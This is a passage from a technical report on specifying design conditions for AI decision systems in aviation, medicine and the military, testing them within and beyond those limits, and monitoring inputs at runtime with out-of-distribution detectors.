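Novelty data is harder to deal with. In the aviation example, the engineers described takeoff by altitude and Mach number but left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same speed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. The problem is real, but the paper's figures exaggerate it, since a rise from −20°C to 30°C lowers the Mach number by less than 10%. Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect such cases in use, because engineers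 who knew what to monitor would already have made it a parameter. Sometimes an impossible output reveals the error, but this can't happen with the X-ray tool, because both of its outputs are always possible.

An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the written design conditions. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the manufacturer intended the component for them too, the written range is too narrow and should extend to Mach 0.5. Staff should therefore review the cases that the system rejects, as some may belong within the design conditions.

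The researchers, who include engineers from Thales and Airbus, report that practitioners are applying the method to collision avoidance and to spacing aircraft on approach. They acknowledge that its validation depends largely on agreement within an industry committee and, eventually, on regulators. The method is a careful way to organise the work, but the researchers do not measure whether it prevents failures.

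### Scope, data and people in military systems

Military staffs have less control over their operating conditions than airlines or hospitals do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises commanders to examine a decision-support system's scope, its data, and how people and the machine work together.

A system passes the scope test if it has a well-defined purpose that its users understand. It passes the data test if its training data supports its conclusions. Data on an enemy is often skewed because sensors cover some areas better than others and the enemy tries to deceive them. For the human-machine test, commanders treat the operators and the software as a single system. People under stress may accept a recommendation because a machine produced it or because it confirms what they already believed. A vehicle detector with a clear purpose and good data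 would still fail this test if exhausted staff approved everything it marked.

CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. To predict where a shell will land, a computer needs its speed, angle and mass and the state of the air. Gunners can measure all of these, and the same equations apply in places where nobody has fired before. To predict whether an enemy brigade will attack tomorrow, a system would need information about its commander's intentions and its troops' morale. Nobody can observe these directly, and CSET notes that accurate models of them are also lacking. A developer could specify a range for morale in an ODD, but no user could tell whether current morale was within it.

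The enemy can also adapt. If it learns that the system treats fuel trucks near the front as a sign of attack, it can send empty ones, and the input will look typical. Wars are also rare and differ from one another, so there are few past cases to use in setting any range.

Some kinds of human behaviour are harder to predict than others. A credit agency has records on millions of borrowers and eventually learns which of them repaid, so it can test its forecasts for groups of similar people. A military staff has no comparable record of enemy decisions. CSET considers some uncertainty about what an enemy will do impossible to remove, and suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable where data is scarce. The design conditions could limit the system to what sensors can confirm, such as how many vehicles have reached a bridge, and leave an analyst to judge why the vehicles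 are there.

Because conditions change during a campaign, CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. A commander might approve a vehicle detector for use in one desert province until the rains begin, to find convoys but not to choose targets near towns. When the approval expired, someone would have to review the conditions.

CSET also recommends that armed forces train operators, test those involved in lethal operations and recertify units regularly. Recertification makes sense because the design conditions include the people involved. If the conditions for using Maven had included a review by Central Command's civilian-harm team, the cuts to that team could have breached them without any change to the software. CSET based its recommendations on an analysis of proposed uses, not on trials comparing units that did and did not adopt them.

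### How statements go wrong

A condition such as "good image quality" or "current intelligence" is of little use if nobody can check it while the system is working. A planner might replace "current intelligence" with a limit on the time since the last review, but this would not have helped at Minab, where repeated reviews left the wrong entry in place. A limit on the time since someone compared the entry with a new satellite image would be closer to what the planner needs to know. Epic's warning about its second sepsis model is easier to apply, because a hospital can see whether a patient's blood count has come back.

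Omitted parameters, such as the scanner manufacturer in Zech and colleagues' study, are harder to notice than unmeasurable ones. But adding every parameter developers can think of would exclude too many ordinary films. If each range includes 95% of ordinary films and the parameters vary independently, a tool with ten parameters would accept only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of them. A parameter has to affect performance enough to justify excluding the cases outside its range.

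A statement can also list the right parameters and ranges but rest on tests of each one separately. Suppose the developer tested the X-ray tool on 1,000 films:

| Test films | Standing | Lying down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Scanner B | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A report that gave results separately by scanner and by position would base every figure on at least 300 films, but it would not show that scanner B had no films of patients lying down. The tool might cope with scanner B's paler images or with the different look of lungs in patients lying down, yet miss a collapsed lung when both make it fainter.

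Developers can rarely test every combination of conditions thoroughly. Four age bands, two positions, two scanners and three levels of exposure give 48 combinations, so a test set with 100 urgent films would have about two films for each. Developers have to decide with radiologists which conditions are likely to interact. If they have no data on a combination of those conditions, the statement should forbid using the system on it until they do.

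### What the law requires developers to declare

Medical device law begins with intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls it the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the manufacturer describes in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. In the United States, it depends on the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which regulators can infer from advertising and other statements as well as the label. If a brochure promised that the X-ray tool "clears healthy patients", it could therefore change the intended use even though the manual forbids this. A suitable statement for the tool might read:

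> The software marks frontal chest X-rays of emergency patients aged 18 or over as urgent so that radiologists can read them first. Radiologists read every film the same day. The software does not diagnose or exclude disease, and staff must not use it to discharge patients.

This covers the users, patients and purpose, but not the scanners, exposure limits or share of urgent films. The US regulation on triage software fills some of the gaps by requiring labelling that describes the compatible imaging equipment, the requirements for input images and the situations in which the device may fail.

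Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. They must describe the human oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider has already planned.

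Article 15 requires a system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it measured that accuracy. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings.

Neither article sets an appropriate level of accuracy or explicitly requires a list of forbidden combinations. A provider might meet the accuracy duty with a few overall figures and a general warning about poor images. A hospital that wants a table like the one for the X-ray tool should ask for it in the contract.

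Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But the standards were not ready in time. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 to allow time for standards and other support to be put in place. The duties will now apply to high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in products covered by EU product law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

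According to Mondaq, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital that installs an X-ray tool in 2027 may therefore never receive the instructions that Article 13 requires, although medical device law would still apply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Civil aviation is handled separately, through aviation law that incorporates the Act's requirements. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 15. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA is also revising the concept paper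 and took comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August 2026.

The industry standard that Kaakai and colleagues were working on is also late. The European standards body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying document on use cases is expected by the end of June 2027. For now, a developer can use EASA's 2024 concept paper to prepare an application, but the agency warns that the guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval.

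## Testing inside the conditions and at their edges

Once the design conditions are written down, developers have to test whether the system works within them and how much worse it performs near and beyond their limits. The results depend heavily on which test cases the developers choose.

### Choosing the test cases

The most common test is a random hold-out. The developer of the X-ray tool might collect 50,000 past films, set aside 10,000 at random, train the model on the rest and count its errors on the 10,000. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate on more films from the same collection and reveals whether the model has just memorised its training films. It gives no information about shift, because random selection puts the same scanners, share of urgent films and shortcuts in both parts, so both come from a single P(x, y).

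Even that estimate is too optimistic if the same case ends up in both parts. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tested models that outline polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions, and had to remove 114 near-duplicates from a public set of 647 breast images. The developer of the X-ray tool should likewise keep all of a patient's films in the same part.

In a later-period test, developers build a model on data up to a certain date and test it on data from after that date. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) used this design for predicting deaths in intensive care. The researchers developed the model on patients from roughly 2008 to 2016 and tested it on 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. They used only the earlier data to decide when to stop training and how to adjust the scores.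 *Drift Happens* (2026) tests each model on every later period, which produces a curve showing how performance declines over time instead of a single figure.

Models often score higher on a random split than on a test from a later period. In *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, the random split raised the AUC by 0.057 on average. One network's AUC was 0.600 on the later period and 0.645 on the random split, but its accuracy was about 69% on both, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. The gap also varies with the starting date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of click prediction, found a gap of about 0.014 from one starting date and less than 0.001 from another.

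A hold-out score can also understate performance on later data. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) used four rounds of a survey in Bangladesh to predict deaths of young children. A random split of the 2022 round alone gave an AUC 0.060 lower than the later-period AUC, because child mortality had fallen by then and the patterns behind it had weakened. Developers therefore can't correct a hold-out score by subtracting a standard amount.

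Testing a system at another site exposes it to different scanners, patients and local habits. A developer with data from several hospitals can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* used this method with 1,782 patients. The model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.769 on the patients used to build it to 0.753 on patients from left-out hospitals, but all the hospitals were in the same city.

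Developers can also alter the inputs, for example by darkening real films in steps. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the answers comes from the darkening. But a film darkened by software may not look like one that a technician underexposed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call tests of this kind stress tests. Some compare performance between groups of cases, and others measure average performance on shifted data. Contrastive tests compare the answers to an original case and an altered copy, as when a tester rewords a question to a language model. They can reveal changes in individual answers that cancel out in an average. If darkening the images made the X-ray tool miss 20 urgent films that it used to flag and flag 20 that it used to miss, its sensitivity would not change, but 40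 patients would get a different answer.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A run of 300 tests with no failures therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a run of 3,000 with no failures supports a claim that it is below 0.1%.

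Only cases that could have produced the failure count towards n. To put a limit on how often the tool misses urgent films, the hospital must test it on urgent films. The emergency department supplies 300 of these in three days, while the screening clinic would need 15 days. The cases must also be independent. If 300 films come from one scanner on one afternoon, a fault in that scanner could affect all of them, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent tests. If the developer corrects the tool after a failure and reruns it on the same films, a clean result proves very little.

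The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. The invented tool misses ten of the 100 urgent films in a day, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 18%. The hospital requires 85% sensitivity, which allows a miss rate of up to 15%, so one day's test can't confirm that the tool meets the requirement. With 100 misses in 1,000 urgent films, the range narrows to 8% to 12%, all of which meets the requirement.

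By the same arithmetic, testing alone cannot certify the most critical systems. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compares safety integrity levels across several industries, which correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. For the most critical aircraft software, the rate is one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. According to aviation's software standard, engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of software errors as they do for random hardware failures.

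### Which combinations to test

A system with six parameters, each divided into four bands, has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of conditions. Running 300 tests on each would take more than 1.2 million cases. At 100 urgent films a day, the hospital would need about 34 years to collect that many, and longer to reach 300 for each of the rare combinations.

Developers can first remove combinations that the design conditions forbid or that cannot occur. Forbidding a single pair of bands, such as one scanner with one position, removes 256 of the 4,096 combinations. Developers can then use pairwise testing, which means choosing tests so that every permitted pair of bands occurs together at least once. This can reveal failures that appear only when two conditions coincide. Without exclusions there are 240 pairs, but each test covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen tests are enough. Covering every set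 of three bands would take at least 64 tests.

One film from each combination can reveal a gross failure but cannot establish an error rate. Developers should therefore use most of the test cases for combinations that are common, or in which radiologists expect the conditions to interact or a missed finding to do the most harm. They should also test on both sides of each limit. Results for 17-year-olds would show how much harm the X-ray tool could do if the age check failed, and whether the age limit could safely be lowered.

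Simulation can supply rare cases. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a system that detects nearby aircraft, designed for altitudes of 10,000 to 15,000 feet, speeds of 300 to 430 miles per hour, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees. Their software samples values from these ranges, and a flight simulator renders the matching scenes. They used the images to train the detector, but engineers can also generate test scenarios from the same ranges. The test results would then depend on how closely the simulated scenes resemble the real sky.

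No formula can determine whether the chosen cases are representative. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which contractors wrote for the agency in 2024, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. The contractors tried several methods on aviation data and found that none was sufficient alone and that all needed careful interpretation by experts.

### Sudden or gradual failure

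Lohn disputes the common criticism that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well within certain bounds and breaks when inputs leave them. In Lohn's view, neural networks do not reliably do either.

He argues that networks fail too often within their bounds to count as working well. In 2020 the best image classifiers mislabelled more than one in ten photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. Even with five guesses per photograph, they failed on more than one in a hundred. One industrial standard sets four safety levels for equipment that people use only occasionally, ranging from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. These classifiers would reach only the lowest level. A classifier that processed ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet even aviation's loosest target, one failure in a thousand hours.

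*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems that sort X-rays without a radiologist, found a median sensitivity of 97.8%. That is high for medicine, but a system with that sensitivity still misses about one in every 45 X-rays it should catch.

The comparison with safety standards can mislead, however, because those standards set targets for a whole system. Lohn acknowledges that redundancy or human intervention can make a system more reliable than its parts. For example, a radiologist who reads every film will eventually find a collapsed lung that the X-ray tool missed. The component's failure rate shows how often the rest of the system has to catch an error.

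To test performance outside the design conditions, Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkening, at ten strengths each. He ran five standard networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually but sometimes fell more steeply. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

Lohn cites a comparison of software and people in speech recognition, though he did not test people on these photographs. The software got 3% to 13% of words wrong in clearly read speech, 23% with Indian accents and 43% with simulated noise. People's error rates also rose, to 22% with the accents and 31% with the noise. The software may have been trained on similar accents and noise, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

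Recent results include both small and large declines. *Automated Segmentation of Coronal Brain Tissue Slabs for 3D Neuropathology* (2025) tested software that outlines brain slices in photographs. The median overlap with a person's outline, where 1 is perfect, was 0.985 on familiar kinds of photograph and 0.981 on an unfamiliar set. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital and a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The balanced accuracy of a third model, based on movement and handwriting, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training.

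These studies show that performance does not always collapse outside the training data. They cannot show whether the large declines were sudden, because each compares a model's results in its original setting with its results in a new one, with no measurements in between. A new language or hospital also changes many things at once. Lohn's graded tests are better for showing how performance declines as conditions change, but they cover only artificial changes.

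The choice of measure also matters. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model whose sensitivity stayed at about 85% on a new group of older trauma patients, while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. At the invented hospital, the same drop in specificity would raise false alarms among the 900 non-urgent films from 54 a day to 270. A modest rise in scores can cause this if many non-urgent films had scored just below the threshold.

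Lohn's argument about failures within bounds has held up better than his argument about gradual decline, which is true of only some systems and changes. Developers therefore need to measure how performance declines as each important parameter changes. If the X-ray tool's sensitivity were 90%, 89%, 86% and 60% at four successively lower exposures, they should set the minimum exposure above the level where sensitivity drops to 60%, with some margin.

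### Equal scores, different models

The shape of the decline can differ even between two models trained in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Training usually starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the seed can determine which one the developer gets.

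The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the hold-out set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's hold-out score barely predicted its accuracy on the altered images. A larger model, first trained on about 300 million other images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still differed much more on altered images than on the originals.

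Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models learned shortcuts because these raised their scores on data from the hospitals where they were trained. Underspecification has a different cause. When a training process is underspecified, a model can score equally well with or without a shortcut, and two models trained the same way may differ in how much they rely on it.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on that camera than on the standard test. Calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches actual frequency, also varied. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each familiar camera but differed clearly on the new one.

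The researchers also tested 15 models that predict kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, because these details partly reflect hospital routine. The models' performance became worse and more variable. Two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

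A buyer therefore shouldn't choose between models on a hold-out score alone. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests based on the requirements of the application. Results on one stress test are often a poor guide to results on another, so a model that performs well on darkened films still needs a test on the new scanner. The results also apply only to the trained model that was tested, so a retrained copy needs its own tests. If developers use stress tests to pick the best of several copies, they should keep other cases for the final assessment, because the chosen copy may have scored highest partly by luck.

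Removing an input that a model should not depend on does not always reduce its accuracy. When the researchers removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, its score on the standard test did not change.

Chance in training also makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to the uncertainty from a limited test set:

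SE² = SE²(test set) + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

SE is the standard error of the difference between methods A and B, and each δ is one method's standard deviation between seeds. If both δs are 1 percentage point, SE is at least 1.4 points even with an unlimited test set, and A must lead by about 2.3 points to have a 95% probability of being better. In the researchers' simulations with realistic test sets, the lead had to exceed 3 points. They estimated the variation from studies with only a few hundred cases and expect less variation in larger studies. A hospital choosing between two finished models can ignore δ because it is buying those exact models, but δ matters again when a supplier retrains one.

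The kind of model can matter more than a small difference in score. Kutlusan and Li compared a model first trained on 142 million ordinary images with models trained only on the medical task. With plenty of training data, the specialised models matched it on images from the training source and drew more precise boundaries. The general model did better on all eight outside test sets, although some overlapped with or resembled the training source. But it missed small lesions more often, so a hospital would need to check that weakness before choosing it.

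### Results from several hospitals

Many developers still do not test their models on data from outside their own dataset. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found that only a third of the studies it reviewed had done so. Where the results could be compared, the AUC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on outside data.

Performance can also rise in a new setting. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model for an eye cancer whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another institution. The reviewers suggest that the patients there may have differed in how often the disease progressed. A score can rise or fall depending on how easy the patients' cases are, even if the model stays the same.

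A supplier's record with one product is also a poor guide to how well another will perform. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent tests of Epic's tools. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions had an average AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic reported, but its first sepsis model performed well below Epic's reported figures.

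In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a product much like the invented X-ray tool. They used films from 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The developer had not used any of these films to build the system. The researchers kept the manufacturer's threshold and did not adapt the software to any hospital. Radiologists who could not see the software's output used a CT scan and the X-ray together to decide which abnormalities were present.

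| Finding | Films with the finding | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 32 | 91% | 76–97% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 21 | 90% | 71–97% |
| Fluid around the lung | 197 | 84% | 79–89% |
| Nodule or mass | 91 | 77% | 67–84% |
| Partial loss of lung volume (atelectasis) | 143 | 64% | 56–72% |

The figure for collapsed lungs looks good but rests on only 21 films, so the software might miss more than a quarter of them.

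Every patient in the study by Basar and colleagues had undergone a CT scan, so the group was probably sicker than ordinary X-ray patients. The researchers counted an abnormality only if radiologists considered it visible on the X-ray. The software's sensitivity to all disease on the CT scans would therefore be lower than the study's figure. The researchers state both restrictions, which allows a hospital to judge how far the results apply to its own patients.

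### What a test report should contain

A buyer or auditor needs enough detail to recalculate the main figures and compare the test with the design conditions. A report on the X-ray tool might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 with its normal threshold, both fixed before the test |
| Cases | 10,000 films from two hospitals that supplied no training data, all taken after the training period |
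| Exclusions | 240 films outside the limits, with the reason for each |
| Correct answers | Two radiologists who could not see the tool's output, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Urgent films | 900 flagged, 100 missed; sensitivity 90% (95% interval 88–92%) |
| Other films | 8,100 unflagged, 900 flagged; specificity 90% (95% interval 89–91%) |
| Breakdown | The same counts for each hospital, scanner, position and age band, and for the combinations that matter most |
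| Stress tests | Sensitivity at five levels of exposure, two of them outside the permitted range |
| Gaps | No test on children; only 12 urgent films from patients aged 18 to 20 |

The counts matter more than the percentages because a buyer can use them to work out the confidence intervals, notice groups that are too small, and calculate with Bayes' rule how many flags would be genuine at its own hospital. The report should also define what it counts as one case. At Michigan, for example, Wong and colleagues found that 13% of hospital stays with an alert from Epic's second sepsis model involved sepsis, but only about 2% of individual scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis began.

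## Checking each input while the system is in use

Once the X-ray tool is running, the hospital can't choose which films arrive, so software has to check each one before the tool's answer reaches the queue. Some checks compare the film with the written design conditions. Others estimate how much it differs from the training data.

### Direct checks of the written conditions

The simplest checks use the information that comes with the input. Rules based on the image file can stop a child's film, a side view or a film from an unlisted scanner, but they need to account for blank fields. A rule that stops films of patients under 18 will let through a film with no date of birth, so the rule should require evidence that the patient is an adult.

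Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify rules of this kind. The rules can also cover the equipment, for example by stopping films from a scanner that has reported a fault or missed its last calibration. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the flow of data and the model's response time as well. If a film reaches the tool 40 minutes late, its place in the queue is out of date even if the image is clear.

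Some conditions concern the image itself, and software has to measure those from the pixels.

### A monitor for a landing air taxi

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the German Aerospace Center built for an air taxi. As the aircraft comes in to land, a neural network searches the pictures from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad. The pilot sees each picture with a box around every person the network finds, and decides whether to land. The network's most dangerous error is missing a person, because the aircraft could land on them.

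The aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, with its camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The network's limits are narrower, and a separate part of the monitor checks each one.

| Condition | Limit for the network | Reason | How the monitor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20–50 m | People look smaller from higher up | Satellite position and a terrain map |
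| Speed | 0–10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the picture | Velocity from the flight controller |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | People look different from the side | Tilt of the aircraft |
| Area | Mapped zones on one airfield | Trees, streets and cars complicate the background | Satellite position and virtual fences |

Satellite navigation gives height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so for the height check the monitor subtracts the height of the ground at that spot, taken from the terrain map. An error in the map would cause an error in the check.

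A second monitor takes four measurements from each picture. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the strength of the colours. The edge measurement is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. Entropy describes the variety of grey levels, where p(i) is the share of pixels with level i:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

With 256 possible levels, H is 0 for a uniformly grey picture and 8 if every level is equally common. The team calculates the four measurements for every training picture, fits a curve to the distribution of each measurement, and sets cut-offs in the tails, where there are few training pictures. A stricter cut-off should make the remaining answers more accurate, but it leaves the pilot without the tool more often.

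The software accepts the network's boxes only if the picture passes both monitors. The design includes a warning light for pictures that fail. Without it, a picture with no boxes could mean either that the pad is empty or that the software has discarded the network's answer.

The team tested the system in October 2022 on twelve drone flights, with mannequins in place of people. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 pictures by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On pictures within the limits, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

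The size of that improvement depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the limits and how far outside they went. The 87% is more informative for a pilot because it means the network still missed about one mannequin in eight under approved conditions. If the aircraft hovers and takes more pictures, the network may well miss the same person again because successive pictures are so similar.

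For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the pictures. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measurement never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the clear pictures. A monitor that used only the other three measurements would have missed the fault. The team had picked its measurements by interviewing experts on machine perception, and the monitor would miss a fault that affects none of these measurements.

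The researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights show that the network performs better within its limits, but not that the monitor makes landings safer.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Rules cannot cover a condition that nobody wrote down, such as a heart on the right side of the chest. Statistical detectors are meant to catch such cases by scoring how familiar each input looks and stopping those beyond a cut-off.

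Most of these checks compute their score from values inside the model. A neural network converts the pixels of an X-ray into a list of numbers called features, written z. It then combines the features into one number for each possible answer, called a logit and written ℓ. The X-ray tool would have two logits, one for "urgent" and one for "not urgent".

The maximum softmax probability is the model's confidence in its preferred answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

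s(x) = maxₖ [ e^(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ) ]

Logits of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.88, and so do logits of 6 and 4, because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits.

The energy score keeps the information about their size:

s(x) = log Σₖ e^(ℓₖ)

The energy score is 2.1 for logits of 2 and 0, and 6.1 for logits of 6 and 4. A low score means that the features do not strongly match any answer the model was trained to give, even if one answer fits better than the rest.

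Other detectors work with the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a film's features lie from the average for the nearest class:

D²(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector for class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose there are only two features, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A film with values of 2 and 2 has a D² of about 4, while one with values of 2 and −2 has a D² of 80. Neither of the second film's values is remarkable alone, but the combination is very unusual, and a check on each feature's own range would miss it. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) reports this problem in a model for managing computing resources,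 where checking any one of the eight inputs alone could not show when the model would fail.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. The k-nearest-neighbour distance does without this assumption. The detector stores the features of the training films and measures how far the new film is from the k-th closest:

d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If k is 10, a film counts as familiar only if at least ten training films lie near it, so a single odd film in the training data cannot make another odd film look normal.

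### Setting the cut-off

Developers can set the cut-off without any unfamiliar films. They might run the detector on 10,000 ordinary films that they kept out of training, rank the films by score, and place the cut-off so that the 9,500 most familiar pass. When the system is in use, the detector will then stop about 5% of ordinary films.

Researchers usually report two figures for how well a detector works. One is the AUROC, also called the AUC, which here is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It covers all possible cut-offs, so a hospital cannot tell from it how the detector will perform at the cut-off the hospital uses.

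The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR@95) is more practical. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the cut-off lets through 95% of familiar ones. The name is confusing because the "false positives" are the unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, not its false alarms. A detector with an FPR@95 of 40% stops 60% of unfamiliar inputs at that cut-off.

Suppose the hospital uses such a detector, and 10 of its 1,000 daily films lie outside the design conditions.

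| Films per day | Outside the conditions | Within the conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Passed | 4 | 940.5 | 944.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detector stops 6 of the 10 films it should stop. It also stops about 50 ordinary films, most of which the tool would have read correctly.

The stopped films still need a place in the queue. About five of the 50 ordinary ones will be urgent, so leaving them at the back would be risky. But if radiologists read all 56 early, along with the roughly 170 films that the tool flags among the rest, they will have about 226 to prioritise, slightly more than the 220 they can manage.

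When the same detector stopped a film, it would be right much more often in the week when a new scanner arrived. If 200 of the 1,000 films were unfamiliar, it would stop 160, and 120 of those would be unfamiliar. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 reflects this difference, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. A hospital has to estimate how common they are before it can judge a detector.

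### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether a film comes from a different source than the training data. A hospital needs to know this, but softmax and energy scores depend on how well the film matches the answers the model was trained to give, and distance scores depend on whether its features are unusual. A film from a new source can have ordinary features and get a confident answer, so both kinds of score can miss it.

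To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart in small photographs, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by their fur, for example, so it may never learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

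A second experiment measured how much a better score could achieve. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers gave a simple linear classifier, which they called an oracle, the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled by group, an advantage no real detector has. The oracle still could not fully separate the two groups on the difficult test sets. Even with the largest network they studied, which had learned from internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on one of these sets.

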